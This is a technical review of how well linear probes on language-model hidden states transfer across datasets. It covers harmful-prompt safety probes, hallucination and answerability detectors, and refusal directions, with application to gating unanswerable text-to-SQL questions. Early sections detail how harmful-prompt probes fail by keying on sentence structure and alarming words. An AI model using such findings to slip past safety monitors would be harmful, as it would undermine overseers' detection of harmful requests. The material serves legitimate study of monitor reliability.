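The experimental evidence on shortcuts comes from tasks that don't involve databases. The most direct tests are on probes that detect harmful prompts, such as requests for help making a bomb. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the last token's hidden state in seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Each probe learned to distinguish one set of harmful prompts from a set of harmless instructions, Alpaca. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same sets, but they detected between 0% and 43% of the prompts in two other harmful sets, HarmBench and AdvBench. Probes on larger models did no better.

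A badly placed threshold could explain low detection rates, because each of these test sets contains only one class. But the probes flagged 5% to 21% of the prompts in Dolly, another harmless set, and in 9 of the 14 combinations of model and training set, they flagged a larger share of Dolly than of HarmBench. No threshold could produce that result if the harmful prompts still ranked above the harmless ones. Sentence form may be the cause, though this is an inference. The harmful training sets consist mainly of questions, while Alpaca, HarmBench and AdvBench consist mainly of instructions, so a probe that had learned to treat questions as harmful would fail in this way.

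To test for shortcuts directly, Wang and colleagues trained probes on AdvBench itself, then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content in the prompts while keeping the sentence structure, so "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". GPT-4o then paraphrased these harmless versions to change their structure too. The table shows the percentage of prompts that the probes flagged as harmful.

| Model | Original harmful prompt | Harmless, same structure | Harmless, new structure |
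|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 99.0 | 75.6 | 17.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.5 | 79.4 | 4.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.5 | 73.6 | 0.2 |

The probes flagged about three-quarters of the harmless prompts until the structure changed. The last column may slightly exaggerate the role of structure, because a language model wrote both the paraphrases and Alpaca, and the probes may have classified the paraphrases as harmless because of that style. Vocabulary also mattered, as the probes flagged 40% to 80% of harmless prompts such as "How to kill a Python process", which contain alarming words.

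The models had the information that the probes missed. When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether prompts were harmful, the models answered correctly at least 96.5% of the time on each of four datasets. Changing the layer didn't fix the probes. Even at the first layer, their accuracy fell from 94–98% on familiar data to 23–33% on AdvBench. Ren and colleagues' probe also did about as well at layer 5 as at layer 21 on familiar data, but that is weak evidence of how well it would transfer from either layer.

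These results may only partly carry over to schemas. Harmfulness is mostly a property of the prompt as a whole, whereas answerability depends on comparing two parts of it, the question and the schema. If that comparison is harder to read from hidden states, shortcuts could be a bigger problem in text-to-SQL. But the staff of two hospitals probably write more alike than the creators of two harmful-prompt datasets.

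*Geometry-Lite* (Sim and Park, 2026) found a smaller loss with more varied training data. Using nine models, Sim and Park trained probes on six harmful-prompt benchmarks and tested them on the seventh, holding out each benchmark in turn. The best single-layer probe averaged an AUROC of 0.842 on the held-out benchmarks, compared with 0.941 when all seven contributed training data. Held-out AUROC ranged from about 0.75 on BeaverTails and ToxicChat to 0.975 on XSTest. Because AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, these losses mean that the probes ranked prompts less accurately.

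Part of the drop comes from how Sim and Park calculated the two figures. They calculated the 0.941 on prompts pooled from all seven benchmarks, so a probe can score higher by recognising benchmarks with a high share of harmful prompts. The 0.842 is an average of scores from within single benchmarks, where recognising the benchmark doesn't help.

Sim and Park also compared two ways of finding a direction that separates the classes. An optimised linear probe adjusts its weights to reduce errors on the training data. A difference-in-means probe scores prompts along the difference between the two classes' average hidden states. They measured separation as the gap between the classes' average scores divided by the spread within the classes. On the three benchmarks they had marked as hard in advance, the optimised probe's separation fell from 2.80 in training to 0.85 on the held-out benchmark.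 For difference-in-means, it fell only from 1.06 to 0.95.

The optimised probe therefore went from a large advantage in training to a small disadvantage outside it, probably because it relied on many features that separated the classes only in the training mixture. Difference-in-means can also pick up shortcuts. In hospital A, the difference between the class averages would include the whole length-of-stay feature. For text-to-SQL, the comparison is mainly a reason to test simple probes alongside TRGE on new databases, even though Ren and colleagues' linear probe did much worse on familiar data.

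### Evidence from hallucination and answerability probes

Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, trained classifiers that use the contribution of each neuron in a model's feed-forward layers to predict whether the model's answer is wrong. A penalty leaves only a small set of neurons with any weight. They trained one classifier in each of six domains (general knowledge, law, finance, science, moral judgement and code) and tested it on all six. Across five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, AUROC averaged 0.783 on the training domain and 0.563 on the other domains.

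The code classifiers were weak even on code, with an AUROC of 0.585, but the other five domains also averaged higher within a domain (0.82) than between domains (0.59). Transfer was best between law and science, at about 0.7 in each direction. Some transfers were far below chance, including 0.210 from code to moral judgement in one model and 0.256 from law to moral judgement in another. A domain term that changes sign would produce results like these, although some test sets had as few as 26 items.

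Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that different kinds of knowledge involve different hallucination neurons, but their domains also differ in format, which the experiment doesn't control for. The tasks include answering trivia questions, classifying the sentiment of financial news, and judging whether code is vulnerable. If a model calls nearly all code safe, its errors are the vulnerable samples, and a classifier can predict them by recognising vulnerable code. That wouldn't help it predict errors in moral judgement. Vaddi and Vaddi argue that differences between neurons rule out such surface explanations, but neurons respond to format as well as to knowledge. The selected neurons also weren't very stable. When the classifier was retrained on the same domain with another random seed, the two sets shared on average only 47% of their combined neurons.

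The study closest to text-to-SQL is *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025), which is about answerability itself. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues trained probes on 2,000 SQuAD questions, each with a passage in the prompt that either contains the answer or doesn't. In text-to-SQL, the schema plays a similar role to the passage, though it lists columns rather than facts. The researchers compared linear probes with sparse autoencoder features. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a hidden state as a long list of features, most of them zero, in the hope that each has one clear meaning.

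On SQuAD, the linear probes reached about 90% accuracy and the best single features about 80%. Elsewhere, the linear probe did well on equations with an undefined variable but badly on questions about celebrities, and the autoencoder features did badly on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about passages. The celebrity questions depend on what the model remembers, not on a passage, so part of that failure may come from a change in what makes a question unanswerable.

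Heindrich and colleagues also found single features that worked well on BoolQ, the equations and the celebrity questions, but they weren't the ones chosen by SQuAD accuracy. The SQuAD labels didn't identify these useful features, just as hospital A's labels can't determine *a* and *b*. Using more features improved accuracy on SQuAD but didn't beat the best single feature on other data.

BoolQ's unanswerable items each pair a question from one item with a passage from a similar one, which gives only one type of unanswerability. This may also help explain why probes trained on BoolQ transferred considerably worse than probes trained on SQuAD. A text-to-SQL probe trained only on deleted columns could have the same weakness.

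### A more favourable result

Luan, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Lyapunov Probes for Hallucination Detection in Large Foundation Models* that their probes generalise well across datasets. During training, they made increasingly large changes to the input or hidden states and penalised the probe if its confidence rose as the changes grew. They trained probes on the trivia questions in TriviaQA and tested them on PopQA, which asks about named entities, and CoQA, which consists of conversations about a passage. The scores below are AUPRC (area under the precision–recall curve), in per cent.

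| Model | CoQA, trained on CoQA | CoQA, trained on TriviaQA | PopQA, trained on PopQA | PopQA, trained on TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 76.1 | 71.5 | 63.4 | 54.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | 81.3 | 67.7 | 67.1 | 53.5 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 89.0 | 73.1 | 64.0 | 48.7 |
| Falcon-7B | 66.0 | 47.8 | 61.2 | 39.7 |

Luan and colleagues call the losses modest and put them at 5 to 16 points, but their own figures range from 5 to 21 points and average 14. Only Llama-2 on CoQA had a small loss. Something useful still transferred, as every probe trained on TriviaQA beat the best baseline that needed no trained probe by 11 to 35 points.

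PopQA, at least, wasn't very different from the training domain, TriviaQA. Both consist of short factual questions that the model answers from memory, so a general signal of name familiarity could help on both. Yet the average loss on PopQA was slightly larger than on CoQA, where the format changes much more. In all three datasets, the label also records whether the model can answer correctly. None of them involves a change like adding a discharge date, which reverses the correct label without changing the question.

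It is also unclear how much the special training helped, because Luan and colleagues didn't include an ordinary probe in the transfer test. Using their method on schemas would need care because adding a column can make a question answerable, so the probe's confidence should sometimes rise when the input changes.

### Controls for a text-to-SQL probe

A bag-of-words classifier, which uses only word counts, is a simple check for shortcuts. Wang and colleagues used a version that also counts short phrases, and it scored between 84% and 100% on the data where their probes scored over 98%. With a baseline this high, the test can't rule out that the probe relies on vocabulary, though it doesn't prove that it does. Ren and colleagues' baselines don't include such a classifier. In text-to-SQL, it would help to train one on the questions alone and another on the schemas alone. Neither could check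 the question against the schema, so a high score from either would expose a shortcut, except on cases like small talk, where the wording alone shows that the question is unanswerable.

Another control is to shuffle the training labels and train the probe again. A probe with 19 million parameters may well memorise a few hundred random labels, so only its score on held-out questions matters. If that score is reliably above chance, the evaluation is flawed, perhaps because the researchers used the test questions to choose the layer or the training epoch. Vaddi and Vaddi ran a test of this kind and found a significant signal in 57 of 60 within-domain experiments, but the test couldn't show what the signal was, because shuffling breaks the labels' link to shortcuts as well as their link to mismatches.

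A developer who suspects that a probe uses topic as a shortcut can shuffle the training labels within each topic. This keeps the link between topic and label but removes any further information the schema provides about the label. If a probe trained on the shuffled labels scores as well on the real test labels as the original probe, topic alone can account for the original score.

Minimal pairs test the mismatch directly by keeping the question fixed and changing one element of the schema so that the correct label changes. In the formula above, *d* is the same for both members, so their scores differ only by *a*. Deleting a column also shortens the schema, so the fairest comparison is between a schema that has lost a needed column and one that has lost an irrelevant column of similar length.

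*Explainable Semantic Text Relations* (Aperstein, Gottlib et al., 2025) made similar edits to prose. It used GPT-4.1 to remove chosen information from SQuAD passages so that particular questions could no longer be answered, and a language model checked the passages before and after the edits. Deleting a column is simpler, but someone still has to confirm that no other column, such as a stored `length_of_stay`, supplies the same information.

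Even minimal pairs can leave a shortcut if the same column is always the missing one. A probe could learn to refuse whenever `discharge_date` is absent, whatever the question. Crossing two questions with two schemas prevents this.

| Question | Schema with `discharge_date` but no `diagnosis` | Schema with `diagnosis` but no `discharge_date` |
|---|---|---|
| What is the average length of stay? | Answerable | Unanswerable |
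| How many patients have diabetes? | Unanswerable | Answerable |

Each question and each schema appears once with each label. A classifier that only adds a score for the question to a score for the schema therefore gets an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on these four items, whatever those scores are. To do better, a classifier has to use the combination of question and schema.

Developers can build such a test from any benchmark that includes correct SQL, because the SQL shows which columns each question needs. They can test for ambiguity in the same way. For example, a question about maximum capacity is clear when a stadium table has a single `capacity` column, but replacing that column with separate ones for standing and seating makes it ambiguous. A probe that had learned only to detect missing columns might not flag the question.

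## Whether different kinds of unanswerable question share one signal

A probe that uses no shortcuts can still fail on a new database. Suppose every unanswerable question in its training data asked about a column the database didn't have, but users of the new database mostly ask ambiguous questions or want forecasts. The probe will catch these only if the language model's hidden states represent them much like questions about missing columns. The new database's owner may also define "answerable" differently, and then even a probe that applied the old definition perfectly would misclassify some questions.

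### Transfer within and between grounds

In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues tested how well probes transfer between three kinds of unanswerable question. They used two datasets for each kind, none of which involves a database.

| Ground | Dataset | Unanswerable items |
|---|---|---|
| The question omits something | SUM | Maths problems with a small edit that removes the answer |
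| The question omits something | UMWP | Maths word problems that can't be solved as stated |
| The passage omits something | SQuAD 2.0 | Questions that the accompanying passage doesn't answer |
| The passage omits something | MuSiQue | Multi-step questions with one needed paragraph swapped for a similar one |
| Nobody knows | SelfAware | "Did we invent math or discover it?" |
| Nobody knows | KUQ | Questions about the future, unsolved problems, controversies and counterfactuals |

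Each dataset had about 600 questions, half of them unanswerable. The researchers ran each prompt once through each of six open models with 8 to 31 billion parameters and trained linear probes on the last token's hidden state. They then tested each probe on the other datasets without refitting it or the constants that rescale its inputs. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) had already reported an internal signal of solvability in reasoning models, but only for maths.

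| Training and test data | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Same dataset (average for each model) | 0.94–0.98 |
| One maths set to the other | 0.77–0.97 |
| SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue, either direction | 0.77–0.90 |
| Maths and SQuAD 2.0, layer chosen on four datasets | 0.66–0.94 |
| Maths and SQuAD 2.0, layer chosen on six datasets | 0.38–0.94 |
| Maths and MuSiQue, layer chosen on six datasets | 0.17–0.90 |
| SelfAware to SUM | 0.46–0.57 |

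Transfer within a ground worked in every model and both directions. Vocabulary is unlikely to explain this, since a bag-of-words classifier did no better than chance on SUM or MuSiQue. Transfer between maths and passages depended heavily on the model and the layer. A probe that scores 0.17 ranks most pairs backwards, as in the earlier hospital example.

The choice of layer matters more for a new database than these figures suggest. Kamiński and colleagues used one layer per model for the whole table, the one where probes trained and tested on the same dataset scored best on average. Adding MuSiQue and KUQ to that average moved the chosen layer in three models, for example from 20 to 29 in Qwen3.5-9B, and the worst score between maths and SQuAD fell from 0.66 to 0.38. When they chose the layer using only the training dataset, as a developer with no target labels would have to, average transfer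 in Gemma-4-31B fell from 0.76 to 0.67.

Under a rule set before the first transfer run, the datasets counted as having separate signals if average transfer was 0.65 or lower, or at least 0.20 below the score within a dataset. Four of the six models met this rule, and all six did when the layer was chosen using only the training data. The four models qualified only because of the size of the drop, which shows that much of the signal was lost between datasets. Average transfer in the first analysis was still between 0.72 and 0.83, so some of the signal was clearly shared.

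Training probes on several kinds of unanswerable question at once may recover more of the shared signal. In Qwen3.6-27B, probes trained on all but one domain and tested on the held-out one scored 0.94 on passages, 0.85 on SelfAware and 0.80 on maths. In Granite-4.1-8B, they scored 0.90, 0.77 and 0.67. These scores are upper bounds because the researchers reported the layer that did best on the held-out domain.

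The strong transfer between passage datasets replicates an older result. In *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*, Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023) trained linear probes on three models with 11 to 30 billion parameters, using 800 questions each from SQuAD 2.0, MuSiQue and Natural Questions, a set of Google searches. Performance fell when they moved a probe to another dataset but stayed well above that of probes on the model's first layer, which hasn't yet combined the question with the passage. They concluded that the probes had largely found an abstract answerability signal.

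The first-layer probes are a weak baseline, with F1 scores between 15 and 48. Going by the class counts in Slobodkin and colleagues' test sets, a classifier that labelled every question unanswerable would score 67 on SQuAD, 57 on MuSiQue and 82 on Natural Questions. Even probes trained on Natural Questions scored only 86 to 88 on it. The newer AUROC results are firmer evidence, since guessing scores only 0.5. In both studies, though, the questions in the passage datasets are unanswerable for the same reason, so the probes' success on them doesn't show that a missing passage and an ambiguous question produce the same signal.

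### Whether unknowable questions are a separate case

Probes trained on SelfAware had an AUROC of about 0.995 on SelfAware but were near chance on SUM. One explanation is that models represent questions nobody knows the answer to separately from problems that lack a necessary number. Another is that the probes learned a shortcut. SelfAware takes its answerable questions from factual quiz datasets and its unanswerable ones from elsewhere, so the two classes differ in style, and a bag-of-words classifier scores 0.94 at separating them. KUQ has the same flaw, so testing the probes on it couldn't rule the shortcut out.

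To reduce the influence of vocabulary, Kamiński and colleagues predicted each hidden state from the words in the question, subtracted the prediction, and trained new probes on the remainder. These probes still scored between 0.81 and 0.92 within SelfAware. The table shows how well they transferred from SelfAware to SUM.

| Model | Original AUROC | AUROC after removing word cues |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.47 | 0.61 |
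| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 0.46 | 0.53 |

Removing word cues improved transfer in every model, so the cues probably caused part of the original failure. In three models transfer rose to nearly 0.8, which is hard to reconcile with a fully separate signal. If unknowable questions had their own signal, probes should transfer better between SelfAware and KUQ than from SelfAware to maths. Without the word cues, only Granite clearly showed this pattern, with 0.78 against 0.53. The difference was about 0.02 in three other models, and both Gemma models showed the reverse.

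The answer also depends on which layer is probed. KUQ probes scored above 0.65 on SUM in only one model at the layer chosen using six datasets, but in three models at the layer chosen using four.

The last control compares the angles between directions in the hidden states. Each dataset's direction is the difference between its average unanswerable and average answerable hidden states. In all six models, the direction for unknowable questions was 5 to 16 degrees further from the maths and passage directions than those two were from each other. This gap may not be evidence of a separate signal, because angles depend on how the hidden states are scaled. Suppose the classes differ by (10, 1) in one dataset and (10, −1) in another. The angle between these directions is about 11°. If the first coordinate varies ten times as much as the second, dividing it by ten to put both on the same scale gives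 (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are at right angles.

Whitening rescales every direction in this way, so that the hidden states vary equally in all of them. After whitening, the extra distance was not clearly above zero in any model and was slightly but significantly negative in three. Kamiński and colleagues therefore leave open whether models represent unknowable questions separately. This uncertainty is a reason not to assume that a gate trained on one kind of unanswerable question will catch another.

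The form of the conversation also matters. When users revealed a task over several turns, frozen probes trained on single questions performed at or below chance in the middle and late layers of three of the four models tested. They usually classified the task as answerable one or two turns too early. Probes trained on dialogues did much better, but within a given turn they only matched a bag-of-words classifier.

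### What "refusal" refers to

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. If the internal signal for refusing them also marked impossible questions, a text-to-SQL gate could use it without any labelled database questions. The result reported earlier from *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* suggests that the two signals differ, but it depends on how Du and Hu measured them. They used maths and code questions that break a formal rule, such as one asking for the cotangent of −540°, which is undefined.

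They first removed the 100 directions along which the answerable prompts varied most, to strip out features like topic and format. They then took the difference between the average impossible prompt and the average answerable prompt as a single direction. This direction separated the two classes with an average AUROC of 0.94 across 11 models and both subjects. The safety-refusal direction was the difference between the averages for 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts. The average cosine between the two directions was 0.087, an angle of about 85°.

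The removal step affects this result, just as whitening affected the previous one. Without it, the average cosine was 0.24, and Gemma-3-4B reached 0.78 on code questions. Du and Hu attribute about 81% of the overlap to the removed directions, which they argue carry surface features rather than impossibility. The models' behaviour gives some independent support. In a smaller test, four models each received 50 impossible prompts per subject and never explicitly refused, although many answers noted that something was undefined or would raise an error.

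*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. They built 213 sets of four matched prompts. In each set, one prompt asks about something fictional or unsupported, another asks for something sensitive, and each has a similar version that the model should answer. At the layer where the directions for the two types of refusal were most similar, their cosine was 0.70 to 0.79 (an angle of roughly 37° to 46°).

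The two results may be compatible because the models responded differently to the two sets of prompts. Son and colleagues kept only sets in which all six of their models refused both problem prompts and answered both controls, so their directions can include whatever leads a model to refuse for any reason. Du and Hu's models recognised impossible questions without explicitly refusing them, so a direction found from those prompts needn't include anything that leads to refusal. On this reading, models have a fairly general way of refusing, but recognising a problem doesn't always trigger it.

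Even the shared part transfers better in one direction than the other. Son and colleagues' probes trained on safety refusals classified 80% to 86% of the knowledge prompts correctly, while those trained on knowledge refusals classified only 58% to 63% of the safety prompts correctly, where guessing gives 50%. A badly placed threshold may explain some of the gap, since accuracy depends on where the threshold is set.

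"Refusal" can mean detecting that no answer exists, declining to answer, or objecting to the request. Ren and colleagues train their probe to predict whether a question is answerable rather than whether the model refused it, so the probe depends mainly on detection. A direction taken from refusals of harmful prompts would be a poor substitute for this probe, because the model may detect that a column is missing and still write SQL.

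Finding the recognition signal without labels also seems hard. Du and Hu tried four label-free methods for finding the impossibility direction in the same hidden states, and the best had an AUROC of 0.675. A team with an unlabelled log of database questions might have similar difficulty, though no one has tried these methods on schemas.

Du and Hu also argue that their direction isn't a general marker of unanswerability, but their evidence is mixed. Moving the direction between maths and code lowered AUROC by only 0.08 on average, and in an earlier set of eight models, the maths direction scored between 0.59 and 0.90 on questions with a false premise. They describe their main AUROC measure as orientation-invariant, so a backwards ranking with an AUROC of 0.2 counts as 0.8. If they also used it for these transfers, a deployed gate could do worse than the figures suggest.

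Experiments that change a model's hidden states while it writes give a better reason for caution. Adding the impossibility direction made Mistral-7B treat about a third more of the valid maths and code questions as invalid than adding a random direction did. On passage questions, the same intervention had an effect of only 4 to 24 percentage points across four models.

### From these grounds to database questions

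None of these studies used a schema, so any link to text-to-SQL is conjecture. The table pairs database questions with the most similar cases that researchers have tested.

| Text-to-SQL ground | Example | Nearest tested ground | Where the comparison may fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing column | Length of stay with no discharge date | A passage without the answer | A schema lists columns, not facts |
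| Ambiguous term | Maximum capacity when seating and standing are separate | A maths problem missing a quantity | The question has several answers, not none |
| Subjective request | Which ward has the best nurses? | A controversial question | The owner may have an agreed rating |
| Forecast | How many patients will arrive next month? | A question about the future | SQL can extrapolate from past data |
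| Forbidden analysis | What is a named colleague's diagnosis? | A safety refusal | The database may contain the answer |

If the pairing is right, probes for missing columns are the most likely to transfer between databases. Such a probe would compare a question with a schema, much as SQuAD and MuSiQue probes compare a question with a passage, and probes trained on either of those datasets transfer to the other.

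Ambiguity is harder to classify. A maths problem with a missing quantity is incomplete in itself, whereas a question about maximum capacity is ambiguous only because the schema has two matching columns. In that respect it also resembles an unanswerable question about a passage, although the schema has too many candidates rather than too little information. A probe that scores how well each question term matches some column could rate an ambiguous question as very safe, because the ambiguous term matches two columns.

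Subjective requests and forecasts may be easy to detect from their wording. In an example from Ren and colleagues, their production system gave an answerability score of 0.000 to a request about the transparency of a bank's financial statements. Even a score that extreme doesn't show that the probe used the schema. The word "transparency" might have led to the same low score if the bank had stored an agreed transparency rating.

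Dong and colleagues' PRACTIQ covers several kinds of unanswerable question, so text-to-SQL researchers could use it to test whether changing the kind of question is enough to stop a refusal probe from transferring. They would train a probe on one kind and test it on each of the others, using the same databases throughout.

### When owners define "answerable" differently

Some disagreements between databases come from labelling rules rather than hidden states. Ren and colleagues' prompt is stricter than their definition of "answerable". It rules out forecasts, causal explanations, guidance on decisions, and anything that needs deep analysis or a complex model. For MD-Enterprise, experts also based the labels on business logic and safety constraints. A financial company may have good reasons for such rules, but another company with the same tables could reasonably choose others.

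Suppose two hospitals have identical schemas and record every admission, and a manager at each asks, "How many patients will we admit next month?" Hospital A uses Ren and colleagues' rules, so its gate should refuse the question. Hospital B's planning office has defined the forecast as the average of the last three months, so exactly one query is correct and the gate should let the question through. If the probe receives only the question and the schema, it will give the same score in both hospitals, so a shared threshold will produce the wrong decision in one of them.

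Giving each hospital its own threshold works if one is simply stricter than the other, but not if each refuses questions the other answers. Suppose hospital A bans forecasts but answers a question about the effect of a new rota by comparing average stays before and after the change. Hospital B allows forecasts but bans causal questions because a simple comparison could mislead.

| Question | Hospital A | Hospital B |
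|---|---|---|
| How many patients will we admit next month? | Refuse | Answer |
| Did the new rota shorten stays? | Answer | Refuse |

The probe would have to score the forecast as more unanswerable than the rota question at hospital A, and as less unanswerable at hospital B. It ranks the two questions the same way at both hospitals, so even a separate threshold for each hospital cannot make both gates correct. Its AUROC on these two questions is therefore 1 at one hospital and 0 at the other.

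The number of errors this causes depends on how often owners disagree. If two hospitals receive the same mix of questions and label a share δ of them differently, a probe with one threshold makes a mistake at one hospital or the other on every question in that share, so the two error rates add up to at least δ. With 10% disagreement, at least one hospital has an error rate of 5% or more, even if the probe is perfect on everything else. Neither more training data nor a larger language model can lower this limit, because the same prompt still produces the same hidden states at both hospitals.

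One objection is that bans on forecasts or causal questions aren't about answerability. A developer could enforce them with a separate filter and train the probe only on whether a unique valid query exists. That would remove the clearest conflicts, but uniqueness also depends on local conventions. Even with a discharge date, hospitals may differ on whether a same-day visit counts as zero days or one, so there are two correct queries unless the database owner has settled the convention. A knowledge base like the one in *ABISS* could record whether the owner has done so.

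The probe therefore needs a third input, the deployment's policy, which covers its bans and definitions. In Ren and colleagues' template, the rules are fixed text after the question, so the hidden states of the rule tokens could reflect whether the question breaks a rule. In principle, a developer could replace these rules with hospital B's and leave the rest of the prompt unchanged.

Changing the policy text at deployment probably wouldn't be enough. If every training prompt contains the same ban on forecasts, a probe can get the labels right by learning that forecasts are unanswerable, regardless of the policy. To learn to use the policy, it would need training examples that pair the same question and schema with different policies, with the correct label changing between them. A developer could produce some of these examples with little new labelling. Once a person has marked a question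 as a forecast and written the query that an agreed forecasting method would require, the label follows from whether the policy includes that method.

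## Why the refusal threshold moves between databases

Even a probe that avoids shortcuts and detects every kind of unanswerable question can lead to bad gating decisions on a new database. If its scores there are higher or lower overall, the probe still ranks the questions correctly, but the threshold its developers chose on the source data is too low or too high.

### A worked example

Suppose a probe's raw scores follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, and higher scores indicate that a question is unanswerable. On the source database, answerable questions average 0 and unanswerable ones average 2. The developer puts the threshold halfway between them, at 1, so the gate refuses 84% of unanswerable questions and 16% of answerable ones. On two target databases, every score moves by 1.5. The last column uses the hospital competition's scoring, with a fifth of the questions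 unanswerable, and assumes that the model writes correct SQL for every answerable question that the gate lets through.

| Database | Average scores | AUROC | Answerable questions refused | Unanswerable questions let through | Hospital score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 0 and 2 | 0.92 | 16% | 16% | 52% |
| Target with higher scores | 1.5 and 3.5 | 0.92 | 69% | 0.6% | 43% |
| Target with lower scores | −1.5 and 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.6% | 69% | −53% |

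The upward shift makes the gate very annoying to use but lowers the score by only 9 points. The downward shift lowers it by 105 points, which leaves the hospital far worse off than if the gate refused every question and scored 20%. AUROC stays at 0.92 throughout, and moving the threshold to 2.5 on the first target or −0.5 on the second would restore the source error rates exactly.

The schema may be one cause. In Ren and colleagues' prompt, its hidden states are the same for every question about a given database. If a probe takes a weighted sum of the average hidden state, the schema adds almost the same amount to every score for that database, but a different amount for another database. TRGE mixes the tokens before averaging, so the schema may shift its scores less uniformly.

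A shortcut feature can have the same effect if it never varies on the target database. In the earlier example, hospital A's scores were 4 and 0. Nobody asks about length of stay at the library, and its scores were 1 and 0. The probe ranked the library's questions perfectly, but with hospital A's halfway threshold of 2, it would have refused none of them.

Ren and colleagues tuned each threshold on development data from the dataset they were testing, so their F1 scores don't include this kind of error.

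### Directions that transfer better than their thresholds

The most detailed evidence on moving thresholds comes from reading comprehension. *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (Lavi, Milo and Geva, 2025) looked for one direction in a model's hidden states that marks a question as unanswerable from its passage. It tested Llama-3-8B and Gemma-3-12B on 4,000 questions, half of them unanswerable, from each of four datasets: SQuAD 2.0, MuSiQue, Natural Questions and RepLiQA, the last of which uses documents that don't appear on the web.

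Their candidates were difference-in-means directions, one for each layer and for each of the few tokens between the prompt and the model's reply. They added each candidate to the model's hidden states on separate validation questions and kept the one that most raised the probability of a reply beginning with "unanswerable", the word the prompt told the model to use. A question's score is how far its hidden state extends along that direction. They set the threshold at the score that came closest, on the validation data, to catching every unanswerable question with no false refusals.

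When the training and test questions came from the same dataset, the direction caught about 83% of unanswerable questions and a trained logistic-regression classifier caught about 87%. On unseen datasets, the direction's recall fell by an average of 7.4 points and the classifier's by 30.2.

Recall doesn't count false refusals, so a gate can raise it by refusing more questions, answerable or not. The full results for Llama contain both failures from the worked example. Each cell gives the percentage of unanswerable questions refused, then the percentage of answerable ones refused.

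| Direction from | Tested on | Original threshold | Threshold reset on target labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | MuSiQue | 97.9 and 83.6 | 76.7 and 22.8 |
| MuSiQue | SQuAD | 18.5 and 0.4 | 78.1 and 13.0 |
| MuSiQue | RepLiQA | 37.0 and 0.1 | 91.0 and 9.3 |
| Natural Questions | MuSiQue | 96.0 and 71.8 | 95.8 and 70.7 |

The SQuAD direction caught nearly all of MuSiQue's unanswerable questions because it refused most of the dataset's questions. In an average of recalls, high recalls like this one offset the very low ones in the next two rows. Macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two classes, penalises both kinds of error. Across both models, the direction's macro-F1 averaged 83 within a dataset and 71 on unseen datasets.

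Resetting the threshold for each target raised the unseen average to about 80, so the threshold accounts for roughly 70% of the loss. Lavi and colleagues report a remaining gap of 2.6% between transferred and same-dataset directions. The last row of the table is an exception because, by their own selection rule, refusing 96% of one class and 71% of the other is no better than guessing. Either the direction ranks MuSiQue questions very poorly or something went wrong with the reset.

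Lavi and colleagues reset the threshold using 800 labelled validation questions from each target dataset, more than the 300 or so that Ren and colleagues needed to train a whole new probe. Choosing a single number should take fewer labels than that, but it still takes some. *Grounding Probes* (2026), a study of hallucination detection, reports F1 at a fixed threshold of 0.5 because tuning the threshold on the test data would give an upper bound. Lavi and colleagues kept their validation and test questions separate, so their result after the reset is a fair estimate for a team with target labels, but an upper bound for a team without them.

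The losses of 7.4 for the direction and 30.2 for the classifier are also not a clean comparison. Lavi and colleagues report no threshold reset for the classifier, so a misplaced threshold may explain part of its larger loss. With the original thresholds, the direction was significantly more accurate than the classifier in 7 of 12 transfers on each model. That count rose to 11 on Llama and 10 on Gemma after only the direction's threshold was reset.

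The selection method also leaves some doubt about what the direction represents. Any vector that pushes the model towards the word "unanswerable" does well under that method, whether or not it tracks whether questions are answerable. Adding the chosen direction at full strength made the models abstain on 97% of unanswerable validation questions and 95% of answerable ones. The direction's scores also separate the two classes without any change to the hidden states, which is better evidence that it tracks answerability.

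The threshold matters even when the kind of unanswerable question changes. Resetting the thresholds raised the passage directions' F1 scores from 46–57 to 71–79 on SelfAware, which has unknowable questions, and from 36–46 to 59–62 on CREPE, a set of questions with false presuppositions.

No one has repeated the experiment with schemas. MuSiQue's questions need several steps of reasoning, which may raise the scores of both its answerable and unanswerable questions. Lavi and colleagues didn't test this, but if multi-step reasoning does raise scores, a database whose questions need long chains of joins could raise them too.

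### A gate that refused almost all the maths and none of the passages

Kamiński and colleagues, whose probes often lost accuracy when moved from one kind of unanswerable question to another, also built a working gate. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, they ran it on four models with 8 to 12 billion parameters and 2,368 questions from SUM, UMWP, SQuAD and SelfAware. For each domain (maths, passages or unknowable questions), they used a probe trained on the other two. The gate returned a fixed refusal if the probe's estimated probability that a question was unanswerable was at least 0.5. Otherwise, the model answered as usual. Neither the probe nor the threshold used labels from the held-out domain, so the test is close to a deployment without labelled data.

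The scores below are the share of questions the system handled correctly, either by refusing an unanswerable question or by answering an answerable one correctly. The prompted version replaces the gate with a one-line instruction to abstain.

| Model | No gate | Probe gate | Abstention prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.378 | 0.589 | 0.636 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 0.378 | 0.525 | 0.611 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.427 | 0.609 | 0.663 |
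| Ministral-3-8B | 0.315 | 0.515 | 0.582 |

The gate scored much higher than no gate, but 0.05 to 0.09 lower than the prompt on every model. No gate is a weak baseline, because half the questions were unanswerable and refusing every question would have scored 0.50. On Ministral and Granite, the gate scored only slightly above 0.50.

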